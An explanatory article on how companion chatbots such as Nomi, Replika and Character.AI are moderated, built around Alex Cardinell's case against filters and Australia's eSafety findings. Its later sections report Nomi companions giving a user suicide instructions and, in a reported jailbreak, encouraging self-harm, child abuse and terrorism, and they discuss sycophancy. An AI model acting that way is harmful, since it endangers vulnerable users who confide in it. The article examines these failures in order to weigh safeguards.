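# Alex Cardinell on censoring companion chatbots, and how Nomi moderates them

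## Nomi, its founder, and the ways a companion chatbot can be moderated

Nomi is a companion chatbot, meaning it is built around a lasting character and a continuing relationship with the user rather than around tasks. It belongs to Glimpse AI, a small company in Baltimore. Alex Cardinell, the founder and chief executive, opposes filters on what users and their companions may discuss, and thinks developers should give the AI good values and let it judge each situation. Two better-known rivals have at times imposed restrictions. Replika cut off sexual role-play in 2023, and Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in 2025.

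*Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026), a law-review article on AI companions, puts the number of users in the hundreds of millions. Nomi has a small share of them.

### The product and its founder

A new user gives a name, age and gender and then designs a companion, which the company calls "a Nomi". According to eSafety's *Nomi.AI*, a guide page from Australia's online safety regulator, the user chooses the companion's gender, name and relationship type (friendship, romantic, mentor or custom). The user then picks key traits, such as affectionate, confident, flirty or shy, which they can build on later but cannot change. They also add a backstory and choose a face from a gallery of AI-generated portraits. Users can talk with their Nomi by text or voice, ask it for "selfies", put several Nomis into one group chat, or switch on unprompted messages.

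The company advertises memory above almost everything else. Its claim of "human-level long term memory" in Nomi's App Store listing is marketing, not a measurement. But a companion needs some lasting memory to be more than a novelty, and that memory makes any later change to the software more consequential.

The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, described the business as a self-funded private company with seven full-time employees, who often work remotely, and an unlit office without a sign. The company told eSafety that it had no dedicated trust and safety staff or moderators. Prices ran from a free basic plan to $99 a year for a plan with voice calls. By the company's own count, more than a million users had tried a Nomi relationship, so the number of regular users must be lower.

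Nomi is for adults only. The Banner described the age rule as an honor system, in which users confirm that they are 18 or older. Once they do, the company allows all types of conversation, including sexual and violent themes. The Daily Dot noted that the company had advertised Nomi as "an uncensored AI companion with memory and a soul".

Cardinell built websites and computer games as a child in Maryland and dropped out of Carnegie Mellon University to found technology companies. He started Nomi in 2023. He talks regularly with its users and has become something of a spokesman for AI companionship, though he told The Banner that AI "cannot fully end loneliness" but could change it a great deal. He told Digital Trends that Nomi runs on "an in-house model that we have trained on our own data" and that much of the rest has to stay secret. Outsiders therefore know Nomi's methods mainly from what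 the company tells them and how the chatbot behaves.

### How a reply comes about, and where a company can step in

A language model writes the chatbot's replies by predicting text. Given everything in front of it, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. If *c* stands for the text the model starts from, the probability of a whole reply is a product of these steps:

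P(reply | *c*) = p(w₁ | *c*) × p(w₂ | *c*, w₁) × p(w₃ | *c*, w₁, w₂) × …

A typical companion app rebuilds the starting text *c* at every turn from standing instructions, the character's name, traits and backstory, notes saved from earlier conversations, the recent exchange, and finally the user's new message. So the character a user knows comes partly from training and partly from this text.

A company can intervene before any conversation starts by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples or ratings to change how it behaves. Developers might write sample conversations in which a companion responds well to a grieving user, or ask people to rate pairs of replies. Training then makes replies like the preferred ones more probable. Value training is fine-tuning meant to give a chatbot good character, so that it judges cases itself. Cardinell's position relies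 on this method. It is attractive because a disposition learned from examples can carry over to situations that no developer foresaw. But it changes only probabilities, and nobody can tell what the finished model has learned just by inspecting it. Developers find out by testing, especially by red-teaming, which means deliberately probing a model for harmful behaviour to find and fix weaknesses.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to give refusals, replies in which the model itself declines to continue with a subject. A companion can refuse in character, as in "I don't want to play that scene," or drop its persona, as in "As an AI, I cannot assist with this request."

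The system prompt is a set of standing instructions given to the model before the user's messages. A company can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, for example by adding an instruction to take any mention of self-harm seriously. But the model may not always follow the instruction, and a long conversation or a persistent user can make it less likely to.

The company can also intervene outside the model, by checking the user's message before the model receives it or the reply before the user sees it. The simpler tool for either check is a keyword blocklist, a list of words or phrases that trigger a block, a warning or a set reply. A blocklist containing "kill myself" will catch a student joking about homework and miss a person who writes that everyone would be better off without them. The other tool, a classifier, is a separate program that scores a message for a kind of harm,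 such as self-harm, whatever words the message uses. A blocklist or classifier that stops or replaces messages independently of the chatbot model is a hard filter.

Checks on users' messages and checks on the model's replies catch different failures. A check on the user's message can't catch harmful content that the model produces in response to an innocent message. eSafety treats the two checks separately, partly for this reason. It criticised several companion services for not checking for prompts about child sexual abuse material across all their models, and many for not checking the models' output.

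Classifiers miss some people in danger and flag others who are not, and when danger is rare, most flags can be wrong. Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that 100 of 100,000 messages come from someone at real risk. The classifier catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one per cent of the other 99,900, which is 999 messages. Only about 8 per cent of the 1,089 flags are right. Raising the score needed for a flag would cut the false alarms but miss more people in danger. Whether 999 false alarms matter depends on what the company does with a flag. A user who is merely having a bad day loses very little if shown a discreet link to a helpline, but loses more if a script replaces the companion's answer, perhaps when they most wanted one.

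The helpline link is an example of a notice shown outside the chat, such as a banner or pop-up, in which the company addresses the user directly without changing what the companion says. Companies use these notices mostly for crisis referral, which means pointing a user who may be at risk to a helpline or other human support. A companion can also make a crisis referral in its own reply. All these measures are guardrails, which are rules or mechanisms that limit harmful output, including hard filters, refusals and crisis referrals.

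Much of the argument about Nomi depends on the difference between shaping the model and checking its text. Fine-tuning and system prompts change what the companion is likely to write. Hard filters leave the companion unchanged and act on text before it reaches the model or after the model writes it. A company can count how often a filter is triggered and show a regulator the rule. But a filter often checks only one message or a short stretch of conversation, while the model can use the character, the saved notes and the recent exchange.

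### Replika, February 2023

Moderation of companion apps became contentious early in 2023, when Replika, then the US market leader, stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role-play. In *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, Tong (2023) reported for Reuters on Travis Butterworth, a Denver leatherworker who considered himself married to a Replika named Lily Rose. In early February, the chatbot began rejecting his advances. Users who suggested anything sexual received the line "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Butterworth called Lily Rose "a shell of her former self", and another user said the company had in effect lobotomized his companion.

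Motherboard reported that the company had made the change through its filters. But the replacement text appeared as the companion's own words, and many users took it as rejection by someone they knew. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the moral standing of AI systems, points out that users also had no warning.

Accounts differ on why Replika acted. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content, and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, treat the removal as a response to that order. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, told Tong that neither the ban nor investors had anything to do with it and that she wanted to set safety and ethical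 standards. Kuyda later restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February, two days before the order. That date fits her account slightly better, though a company may simply choose the first of the month. She also gave The Decoder a more general reason, saying that with models as powerful as they had become, she did not see how to make the experience both unfiltered and "really safe for everyone".

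De Freitas and colleagues measured the reaction in 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before 3 February to about 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose only from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts did not rise over the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the time of year nor updates in general explain the jump. Posts that mentioned mental-health trouble went from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of all posts, and posts that mentioned a refund went from 3 to 321.

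Later writers repeat the figure of a fivefold rise in mental-health posts, but it rests on 67 posts, which the researchers found with a dictionary of phrases. People who post on a forum during an uproar are also not typical customers. When the researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental-health effects, they judged that 34 explicitly described such struggles, and that 32 blamed changes in the writer's Replika. This evidence makes it hard to doubt that some users were in real distress, but the extent of that distress across Replika's roughly two million users remains unknown.

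A survey in the same paper helps explain the strength of feeling. The researchers asked 120 Replika users to rate how much they would mourn, out of 100, if they permanently lost various things. The average was 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Replika's chief executive helped recruit the participants through the company's official channels, which probably attracted the most attached users.

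On 24 March the company partly relented and restored erotic roleplay for some users. According to Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, Kuyda told customers that the only way to make up for their loss was to return their partners "exactly the way they were". A day later she said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. It was still too early to tell how many wanted to.

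The episode supports the case against filters because it suggests that a filter can damage the relationship a companion company sells. But it is evidence about only one kind of filtering. Replika took away something that customers already had, and some had paid for, overnight and without explanation. A limit in place from the first day might have caused no grief.

### Character.AI, 2024 to 2026

Lawsuits created pressure in the opposite direction. Character.AI lets users chat with a wide range of characters or create their own, and Futurism noted that the company had always marketed it as safe for ages 13 and over. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the firm over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families then sued, accusing the platform of giving their children sexual content or of encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence, according to CNN's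 *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The firm agreed to settle five cases in 2026, including Garcia's, so no jury decided in those cases whether the chatbot had caused the harm. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued on 8 January, alleging "unfair, deceptive, and dangerous acts and practices".

Character.AI filtered some content. Tong reported that it had removed pornographic content around the time of Replika's change, and the company replied that it had never supported such content. But a rule against pornography does little to help a teenager in despair who has grown attached to a character.

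After the lawsuits, the company added pop-ups that directed users to mental-health resources. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) then reported on 29 October 2025 that, from 25 November, users under 18 would no longer be able to hold back-and-forth conversations with characters and could make only one-off stories or videos. This ban removes a group of users instead of moderating messages, and it works only if the company can tell which users are under 18.

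Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Under Chapter 11 a company can keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, found in the filings that legal costs contributed, but that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without them. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that Character.AI moderated its chatbots too little or too much.

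The platform will probably survive. The company announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million and would keep the platform running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney will pay $20 million for certain other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Accounts of users under 18 are not part of the sale. A court hearing on both deals is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

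Replika's customers were hurt when the company intervened in their relationships with its chatbots, while the families who sued Character.AI say the company did far too little to protect their children. Cardinell and his critics draw opposite lessons from this history, and they disagree about whether a companion's limits should lie in its character, in external filters, or in both.

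## Cardinell's argument against censoring companions

Cardinell set out his case at length on 10 May 2024 as a guest on Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast, in the episode *Meet Kevin’s A.I. Friends* (2024). Kevin Roose, who hosts the show with Casey Newton, had just spent a month talking to 18 companions on six apps and thought Nomi was one of the better ones. The hosts asked why Nomi allowed erotic role-play when other companies prohibited it, and what a Nomi does when a user mentions self-harm. Cardinell's answers, together with a remark he made to another outlet, amount to four arguments, about privacy, silenced subjects, scripted replies and judgement. They don't all support the same conclusion, and the first and last are in tension.

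### Privacy and the bedroom

Cardinell told Hard Fork that he did not want to run the type of company that "tells people how they're allowed to interact with this entity". In Digital Trends' *Nomi is one of the most unsettling (and amazing) apps*, he argued that a company shouldn't impose "its own subjective moral opinions" on private conversations with an AI, just as nobody from the company would "enter your bedroom" to set rules for you and a human partner. The article has no date, but one copy links to stories from about September 2024, which is weak evidence that it appeared around then.

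The case against censoring sexual content between an adult and a chatbot is arguably stronger than the bedroom comparison suggests. Sex usually involves two people, either of whom might be hurt or might not consent. Role-play with a companion involves only the user, and in that respect it resembles reading or writing erotica. Anyone who wants to forbid it has to show that it harms the user, or other people later on, and not just that they find it distasteful.

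The comparison is much weaker for self-harm. Outsiders leave a couple alone because both partners have agreed to what they do, but few would stay out if they heard one partner urging the other to commit suicide. The view that a companion shouldn't encourage suicide is also more than a "subjective moral opinion." Cardinell said that conversations with Nomis should be uncensored in general, but his reason applies to only some of them.

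Glimpse AI also makes the companion, so its design decisions influence users' intimate conversations even without a filter. Roose complained that companions on a couple of apps had sent him love poems after he told them they were only friends. Cardinell attributed this to the "higher order effects" of design decisions. If developers train a model not to reject a user's romantic overtures, because they want users to feel loved, the model may start making overtures of its own. He thought something like this probably happened with Nomi. A user who asked for friendship and got love poems might reasonably want the company to intervene. Nomi also has at least one outright rule, against graphically explicit images, according to Digital Trends.

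Privacy in the ordinary sense gives Cardinell's argument limited support. He told Hard Fork that the company collects little information about who its users are, and that many sign up under pseudonyms. But the company has to store what they say so that a Nomi can remember it. Privacy is a good reason to keep employees from reading the chats, but a weaker reason to oppose an automatic check that no person sees, because the company's software already processes every message.

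### Subjects people can't raise elsewhere

When Roose asked about erotic role-play, Cardinell described a user who "had not told a single soul in the world" about abuse they had suffered as a child until they told their Nomi. He said a company that forbids romance or sex in effect interrupts such a conversation to say "you're not allowed to talk about this". When Roose asked about limits, Cardinell returned to the example and said that a list of banned subjects could be dangerous because talking about abuse to a supportive listener can do a lot of good.

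This is a better argument than the bedroom comparison because it identifies someone a filter would hurt. A blocklist meant to stop sexual content about children could easily block an adult who is describing abuse they suffered as a child. This may be their first attempt to talk about it, and they would learn from being blocked that they can't.

Other users he described would have the same problem. Some are working out whether they are gay or bisexual and have told nobody. Others, such as his own partner, care for relatives. Her mother developed dementia in her fifties, and she did not want every conversation with her friends to be about losing her mother. One man with stage-four cancer has ordinary reasons to talk about dying, but a keyword blocklist would treat many of his sentences like a suicide threat.

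But this argument applies only to bans on subjects. A classifier can score a message for sexual content about children without flagging every mention of abuse, though it will make mistakes. A company could also leave users' messages alone and check only the companion's replies. The user in Cardinell's story could then have said everything they wanted to, and the filter would still have blocked any reply that sexualised the abuse. The story is also a single case, told second-hand, and Cardinell did not say whether the user later told another person.

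### Scripted replies in a crisis

Cardinell told The Banner that members of his extended family had died by suicide, and that this led him to think about how AI could improve mental health.

Newton asked Cardinell what happens when a user tells a Nomi about thoughts of self-harm. Cardinell said that the company trusts the Nomi to read the situation, and that users in that state do not want a "hand scripted response". Roose asked whether he meant that the companion should not suddenly break character and recommend a helpline. Cardinell replied that a Nomi could certainly recommend one in character if it judged that to be right, but that if the words were out of character, the user would realise that "this is corporate speak talking".

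The worry is a serious one, because someone who has confided only in a companion may stop talking if its reply seems to come from a company protecting itself. The companion then has no further chance to persuade them to seek help. The reaction to Replika's stock line in 2023 gives the worry some support, although that line was about sex.

Newton thought this was a clear case for the company to step in with resources, and said that treating staying in character as the most important thing "seems kind of absurd to me". Cardinell answered that users turn to a Nomi because "they want a friend to talk to them as a friend". He said that if the friend gives them a number to call, that is right, but that often the best response is to hug them and say it will be okay, as he had done in a past relationship.

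"But you're a human being," Newton said. A person can watch for signs that someone is making a plan and step up the response, and he did not think an AI was in a position to do that. His point about noticing signs is weaker, because a language model can pick up many of them from text. His point about stepping up the response is harder to answer, because a friend who holds someone is in the room and can stay the night or take them to a hospital, while a Nomi can only write that it is hugging the user.

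Cardinell then conceded that there was "a good argument" for displaying resources outside the Nomi's response. He said the choice did not have to be "all or nothing" and that the Nomi could still answer in character while a separate message on the screen offered "resources you can use".

This concession removes his objection to one kind of guardrail, a notice outside the chat. He said only that a company "could possibly" do this, and did not promise that Nomi would. His argument about scripts still counts against replacing a companion's reply, but hardly at all against adding a helpline number beside it.

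### Judgement, memory and the "moral code"

Cardinell does not think a companion should go along with everything. Roose asked where Nomi draws the line, given that Apple bars openly pornographic apps and payment processors can drop a company. Cardinell said Nomi relied less on a list of banned things than on a "moral code" the company tried to instil, so that Nomis would "direct users in a generally good way". He said they had a general sense of what was obviously not okay, though he gave no examples, and would steer the conversation elsewhere. Beyond that, the company trusted the AI "to make the right judgment call for each situation". This approach is the value training described in section 1.

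The moral code is difficult to reconcile with the bedroom comparison. A company that decides what counts as "a generally good way" and trains its companions to lead users there is acting on its own moral opinions. Cardinell could reply that a companion's values are gentler than a ban, since they can adapt to circumstances and the user can argue with them. But users who hit a filter at least know that the company has drawn a line, while they may never notice a companion quietly steering them away from a subject.

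Cardinell argues for trusting the companion largely because it remembers earlier conversations, which he said might help it tell whether a dark remark comes from stress at work or from a mental-health problem. Users spend enough time with it to provide plenty of that context. Cardinell put active use at "multiple hours per day", without an exact number, while Guo (2025), in *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself*, gave an average of 41 minutes.

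A little arithmetic shows how much such knowledge could be worth. Take the invented classifier from section 1, which catches 90 per cent of messages from people at real risk and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. If *p* is the chance, before anyone looks at the message, that its writer is at risk, then the chance that a flag is right is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

With *p* at 1 in 1,000, as before, about 8 per cent of flags are correct. If earlier conversations mention a lost job and a previous suicide attempt, and this raises *p* to 1 in 20, about 83 per cent are correct. The real gain would be smaller, because distressed people who are not in danger also write alarming things and would set off more false alarms. But Cardinell is right that judging one message at a time leaves out valuable information.

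The argument from memory supports using context, but it does not require the companion itself to judge when to show a helpline notice. A company could give the same history to a separate classifier and have it decide.

Reading a situation correctly also doesn't guarantee a good response. In Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (May 2026), Cardinell called sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the hardest problem to solve in companion AI. He says he has spoken with more than 10,000 Nomi users, so he is well placed to notice it. Sycophancy complicates his argument, because a companion that remembers months of a user's despair may understand the user very well and still agree that things are hopeless.

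He also acknowledged to Hard Fork in 2024 that Nomi's memory still had gaps and that it had much progress to make in reading the meaning behind a message, such as whether a short reply meant something was wrong. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these weaknesses have probably shrunk. Sycophancy seems more persistent, since he still put it first two years later.

### How users take new restrictions

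If companions should have limits, users' reactions when a company tightens them matter. In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi (2026) studied Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 about romances with AI. They began with 1.38 million posts from 60 communities and used keywords and language patterns to select 3,383 in which the writers clearly described a relationship of their own. Software then grouped these posts by similar content, and the researchers checked the groups and settled on 28 topics.

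Over time, discussion shifted from happy accounts of intimacy to the platforms' governance, technical problems and effects on the rest of the poster's life. That fits Cardinell's view that users care when a company interferes. But users who post about governance may be welcoming a rule rather than complaining about it, and the shift in topics does not measure how they responded to any particular restriction. The data also end in August 2025, before Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat. Replika's change in 2023 remains better evidence of what an abrupt restriction can do.

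Chang and colleagues also cite earlier research on a Reddit community for people with AI boyfriends, which found that model updates can disrupt these relationships. This is a problem for value training because retraining a model to correct a fault may change the character of every companion that runs on it, including those of users who never encountered the fault. A company can add a helpline notice beside the chat without changing the companion.

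### What the company said in 2025

The most quoted defence of Nomi's policy came from a customer support specialist, not Cardinell. Early in 2025 Al Nowatzki, a podcaster who had been testing how far a Nomi would go, reported to the company that the chatbot had given him instructions for suicide. He asked for a hard stop whenever the subject came up, or at least a message with the US crisis line's number on each reply. According to Guo's February report, the specialist replied that the company cared about suicide awareness but did not want "any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts".

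Cardinell's arguments concern the user's freedom and welfare, while the specialist's sentence concerns the AI's. Defending the specialist's position would require some reason to believe that a Nomi has its own thoughts and that filtering them could wrong it. Cardinell offered no such reason on Hard Fork, where he defended companions by describing how they help people.

An unnamed company representative came closer to Cardinell's position in an email to Guo. The representative wrote that "simple word blocks" and blind refusals to discuss sensitive topics had severe consequences of their own, and that the company's approach was to keep teaching the AI to listen, to care about the user and to have "a core prosocial motivation". This is a fair criticism of keyword blocklists, but it doesn't address Nowatzki's more modest request, which was for much the same thing that Cardinell had said there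 was "a good argument" for nine months earlier. Cardinell did not respond to Guo's detailed questions, including one about whether Nomi had any other guardrails.

The company defended itself differently in April 2025, after a researcher reported that a Nomi had encouraged suicide, child abuse and terrorism. The Conversation's *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks* (2025) printed its unsigned statement in full. The company said that all major language models "can be easily jailbroken", meaning users can manipulate them into producing what their developers trained them to avoid. It had asked for the evidence, received a detailed summary but no transcript, and concluded this was a "bad-faith jailbreak attempt".

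It is reasonable to judge a product partly by how it treats people who aren't trying to break it. But the defence also weakens the case for relying on the companion's judgement alone. If users can talk a model out of its values, a second check that still works after the model has been persuaded looks more useful. People can get around filters too, but they would have to get past both the model and the filter.

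Cardinell returned to the subject in August 2025, in a statement to the Australian broadcaster ABC. McLennan (2025), in *AI chatbots accused of encouraging teen suicide as experts sound alarm*, quoted him as saying that "a core AI update" had dealt with many of the attacks and that the reports were "likely outdated". McLennan did not quote him on what the update had changed. Cardinell also said that multiple users had told the company that Nomi saved their lives.

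Some of those users may well be right, although people whom a companion has failed are less likely to write in. The users' accounts are evidence that companions can help, but they provide little evidence about filters, because the same people might have had the same help from a Nomi with a helpline number displayed beside it.

### Age limits and misuse

Cardinell accepts one firm restriction, on who may use the app. At the end of April 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, concluded from tests of Nomi, Replika and Character.AI that nobody under 18 should use such companions. Cardinell agreed. Duffy's *Kids and teens under 18 shouldn’t use AI companion apps* quotes him telling CNN, "Children should not use Nomi or any other conversational AI app." Read literally, his statement also covers ChatGPT and goes further than the report.

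He also told The Markup, for its article *Kids should avoid AI companion bots*, that the company condemned "inappropriate usage of Nomi" and was continually working to strengthen its defences against misuse.

The age limit is consistent with Cardinell's argument about privacy, which depends on the user being an adult who can consent. It fits less well with his argument about silenced subjects. Newton said in the Hard Fork episode that at 15, when he was terrified to come out, he could have found it very useful to try a few questions on a chatbot. Teenagers are among those with the most to gain from such a confidant, and Cardinell would exclude them. He evidently thinks the risks to minors outweigh that benefit, so he accepts that protection can sometimes justify closing off a conversation.

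He supported stricter age checks on the condition that they "fully maintain user privacy and anonymity". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, is also concerned about privacy, and The Markup reported that it considers age verification a threat to the free speech and privacy of all users. Cardinell's condition is hard to meet because proving age usually requires an identity document or a face scan. An outside service could confirm that a user is over 18 without passing on a name, though the user would still have to trust that service. The honor system that The Banner found at Nomi fully preserves anonymity, but a child can pass it by entering a false date of birth.

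## What Nomi does instead, and how other firms differ

Cardinell has described Nomi's "moral code" only in general terms. His company, Glimpse AI, gave a fuller account of its methods to eSafety, the Australian regulator. On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent notices to four makers of companion chatbots, Glimpse AI, Character.AI, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they had protected children from July to September that year. It can enforce such notices with civil penalties, according to its *Responses to transparency notices*.

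eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, which came out in March 2026, summarises the replies. eSafety did not test the products to see whether the replies were true. Its commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, has since argued that companies' policies and assurances can't establish whether safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. The replies are therefore good evidence of how Glimpse AI designed Nomi, but not of how Nomi behaves.

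### How Nomi trains for judgement

Nomi starts from another developer's model. The company told eSafety that "we do not do any initial training (pretraining)", which is the long first stage in which a language model learns to write by predicting enormous amounts of text. Cardinell told Digital Trends that Nomi has an in-house model trained on its own data, which can still be true if he meant fine-tuning. But the company's value training has to work on top of whatever the original model had already learned.

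Glimpse AI fine-tunes its model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which means training on people's ratings of the model's replies. Like Character.AI and Chai, it also fine-tunes on its users' past conversations. These conversations show how people talk to companions, but they could also teach the model to say whatever users enjoy hearing, which is one way sycophancy arises.

During this stage Glimpse AI uses a classifier to detect self-harm and child sexual abuse. eSafety did not explain what happens when the classifier finds something. Developers usually either discard the example or mark the reply down, and Chai told eSafety that it does both. Marking down works roughly like this, where *r* is people's rating of a reply, *h* is the classifier's harm score and λ sets the size of the penalty:

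training score = *r* − λ*h*

Suppose raters give 7 out of 10 to a reply that agrees with a user that life is hopeless, and 6 to one that gently disagrees. Without the classifier, training favours the first reply. If the classifier scores the replies 0.8 and 0.1 for harm and λ is 5, their training scores become 3 and 5.5, and training favours the second. A classifier that detected only explicit encouragement of suicide would score both near zero, so training would still favour the first.

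The company also said that thousands of beta testers had tested its model for problems with self-harm and child abuse, and that it had held back models that failed its red-teaming checks for self-harm. Holding back a bad model keeps it from reaching users, but tests can easily miss rare failures. If testers hold 300 conversations about suicide and see no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent, because a model that fails that often has roughly a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 300. eSafety did not report how many such conversations the testers held or what counted as a pass.

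Once a model is in use, Glimpse AI relies on it to notice distress. The company told eSafety that models learn to detect a user's feelings in training, and that well-trained models are "more capable of detecting and responding intuitively and empathetically" when a user is distressed. Cardinell made a similar argument on Hard Fork. The company did not say what it was comparing these models with, and it gave eSafety no measurements to support the comparison.

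After September 2025 the company added what it called "a hidden, always present, and expanded system instruction" to the "Boundaries" section of every Nomi. It tells the companion to reject child sexual abuse and any encouragement of self-harm. Because this is a system prompt rather than a hard filter, the model may still fail to follow it. But it is still a fixed rule, and the company had already trained its companions to have good values, so it evidently no longer thought training was enough for these two subjects.

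### Filters on pictures and characters

Nomi always had some filters. The company told eSafety that it used keyword blocklists on some of its image and video models to detect requests involving child abuse, self-harm or pornography. It advised users who asked for such images to stop, and kept the details of their requests for later red-teaming. It also blocked certain keywords and descriptions to prevent users from creating characters who appeared to be children.

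These filters are consistent with Cardinell's argument about conversation. He trusts a companion because it knows the user and can respond to what they mean. An image generator has no relationship with anyone, and a request for a picture of child abuse needs no sympathetic interpretation. The filters show that the company will enforce a list of banned content where it thinks little would be lost.

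However, the company enforced its ban on child-abuse material rather leniently. Users who repeatedly tried to generate it received a seven-day suspension, which eSafety considered inappropriate for unlawful material. The company did not tell eSafety that it reported such cases to the police or to the US centre that collects them. Its terms of service at the time did not specifically prohibit using Nomi to generate child-abuse material or instructions for suicide.

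### What went unchecked

Nomi probably used six models, since every percentage that eSafety gives for them is a multiple of one sixth. These would be one of the company's own, four unmodified commercial models and one that outside developers had fine-tuned and shared. The company did not check users' messages for self-harm on half of the models, including its own. Its own model is probably the in-house one Cardinell described, in which case the company did not check the conversations themselves, where users are most likely to mention suicide.

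eSafety also found that Nomi did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. A Nomi might still have suggested a helpline in its own words. But the company had no automatic referral to fall back on, more than a year after Cardinell had told Hard Fork that there was a good argument for showing resources outside the chat.

The figures for checks on Nomi's replies are unusable because eSafety reported them in two contradictory ways. In the main text, eSafety wrote that the company had no check for self-harm on 17 per cent of its models and none for pornography on 33 per cent. The description of the accompanying chart gives these as the shares that did have checks. Depending on which version is correct, Nomi checked replies for self-harm on either 83 or 17 per cent of its models.

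The lack of checks for pornography matters less than the lack of checks for self-harm, because Nomi openly allows adults to have sexual conversations with their companions. eSafety was concerned that children could get access. Few children in Australia seem to have done so. In the regulator's survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 0.3 per cent (about six) had ever used Nomi, compared with 5 per cent for Character.AI.

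Glimpse AI also had little way of knowing how well its safeguards worked. It had stopped recording error rates for some tools over a year earlier and had never known them for others. It said that its staff spent time on safety, though nobody had safety as a dedicated job. The company confirmed only two user reports about self-harm in the three months, while Character.AI confirmed 642. Nomi has far fewer users, and a user in despair is unlikely to report the companion they are confiding in, so the low number is not very reassuring.

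### Character.AI, Chai and Anthropic

Character.AI relied much more on external checks. It ran classifiers on both users' messages and characters' replies, and also used blocklists on its adult service. It showed a pop-up when it filtered a reply, and directed users to help when a message matched a list of terms about suicide or self-harm.

Chai told eSafety that it chose not to score the mood of messages, calling this "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". A horror story is full of fear and misery even when its writer is enjoying themselves. Chai instead used a classifier meant to identify what the user wants from the conversation. If the classifier detected an intention to self-harm, a different model wrote the reply.

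| | Nomi | Character.AI | Chai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on users' messages | Classifiers and blocklists on some models, but no self-harm check on its own model | Classifiers on all models, with blocklists on the adult service | Intent classifier on some models |
| Response to signs of self-harm | The companion decides what to say | Directs the user to help if the message matches a list of terms | A different model replies |
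| Check on the chatbot's replies | On some models, but the figures conflict | Classifiers on all relevant models | Automatic scoring on the models it hosts itself |
| Dedicated safety staff | 0 | 37 | 6.5 |

eSafety's account of Chai is also inconsistent. It lists Chai among the companies that did not direct users to help, yet quotes it as saying that the replacement model gave "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". Timing may explain this, because the regulator also lists real-time redirection among the changes that Chai made or planned after receiving the notice. Chub AI, the fourth company, withdrew from Australia.

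A developer can also train a model to use judgement and add external checks for when that judgement fails. Anthropic trains its general-purpose chatbot, Claude, using a published constitution that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also provides for a team that monitors how people use its products, and for "real-time safeguards" that may block or limit some outputs. Anthropic has vastly more money and staff than Glimpse AI, a company of seven, which may not be able to afford the same system.

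### Two messages

Two invented messages show how these designs might work. In the first, an adult writes, "I was nine when my uncle started sexually abusing me. You're the first one I've told." In the second, a user writes, "I've given the dog to my sister and paid the last of the bills. Everyone will be fine now."

A blocklist that flags a child's age near a sexual word would stop the first message, even though the writer is asking for nothing improper. It would allow the second because no word in it refers to death.

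At Nomi, the first message would reach the companion unless a check on child-abuse content stopped it, and a well-trained companion could respond with the kindness Cardinell hopes for. The hidden Boundaries instruction adds a small risk, since a model told to reject child sexual abuse might back away from a person describing it. Memory could help most with the second message, since a Nomi that knows how much the user loves the dog might ask why they gave it away. But it might also congratulate them on getting organised, and then nothing else in the system would offer help.

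Character.AI's classifiers might recognise the first message as a disclosure, but its blocklist could still block it. The second message would probably not trigger a referral on the adult service, where the company tied referrals to a list of terms. A more obvious message, such as "I want to kill myself", would reliably trigger one. This is an advantage over Nomi, whose companion might or might not mention a helpline.

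Chai's intent classifier should let the first message through, since the user wants to confide in someone, not produce sexual content. If it gets this wrong, the result could be worse than a block. Chai said that its replacement model refuses to engage and condemns the content in cases of child abuse, so a survivor's first disclosure would be met with condemnation. The classifier is more likely than a word list to catch the danger in the second message. The user would be told where to find help, but by a different model from the companion they had been talking to, which is close to the "corporate speak" that Cardinell objects to.

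A helpline link displayed beside the chat would avoid most of these costs, but it would still depend on something noticing the second message.

### How well models detect harm

*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise harm in conversations with companion chatbots. The researchers collected screenshots of Replika chats that users had posted on Reddit between 2021 and 2026, used six language models to pick out potentially harmful conversations, and kept 2,123 for the final set. A human annotator sorted each into one of eight kinds of harm, such as self-harm, manipulation or substance abuse, or marked it harmless. The researchers then asked 20 models to do the same.

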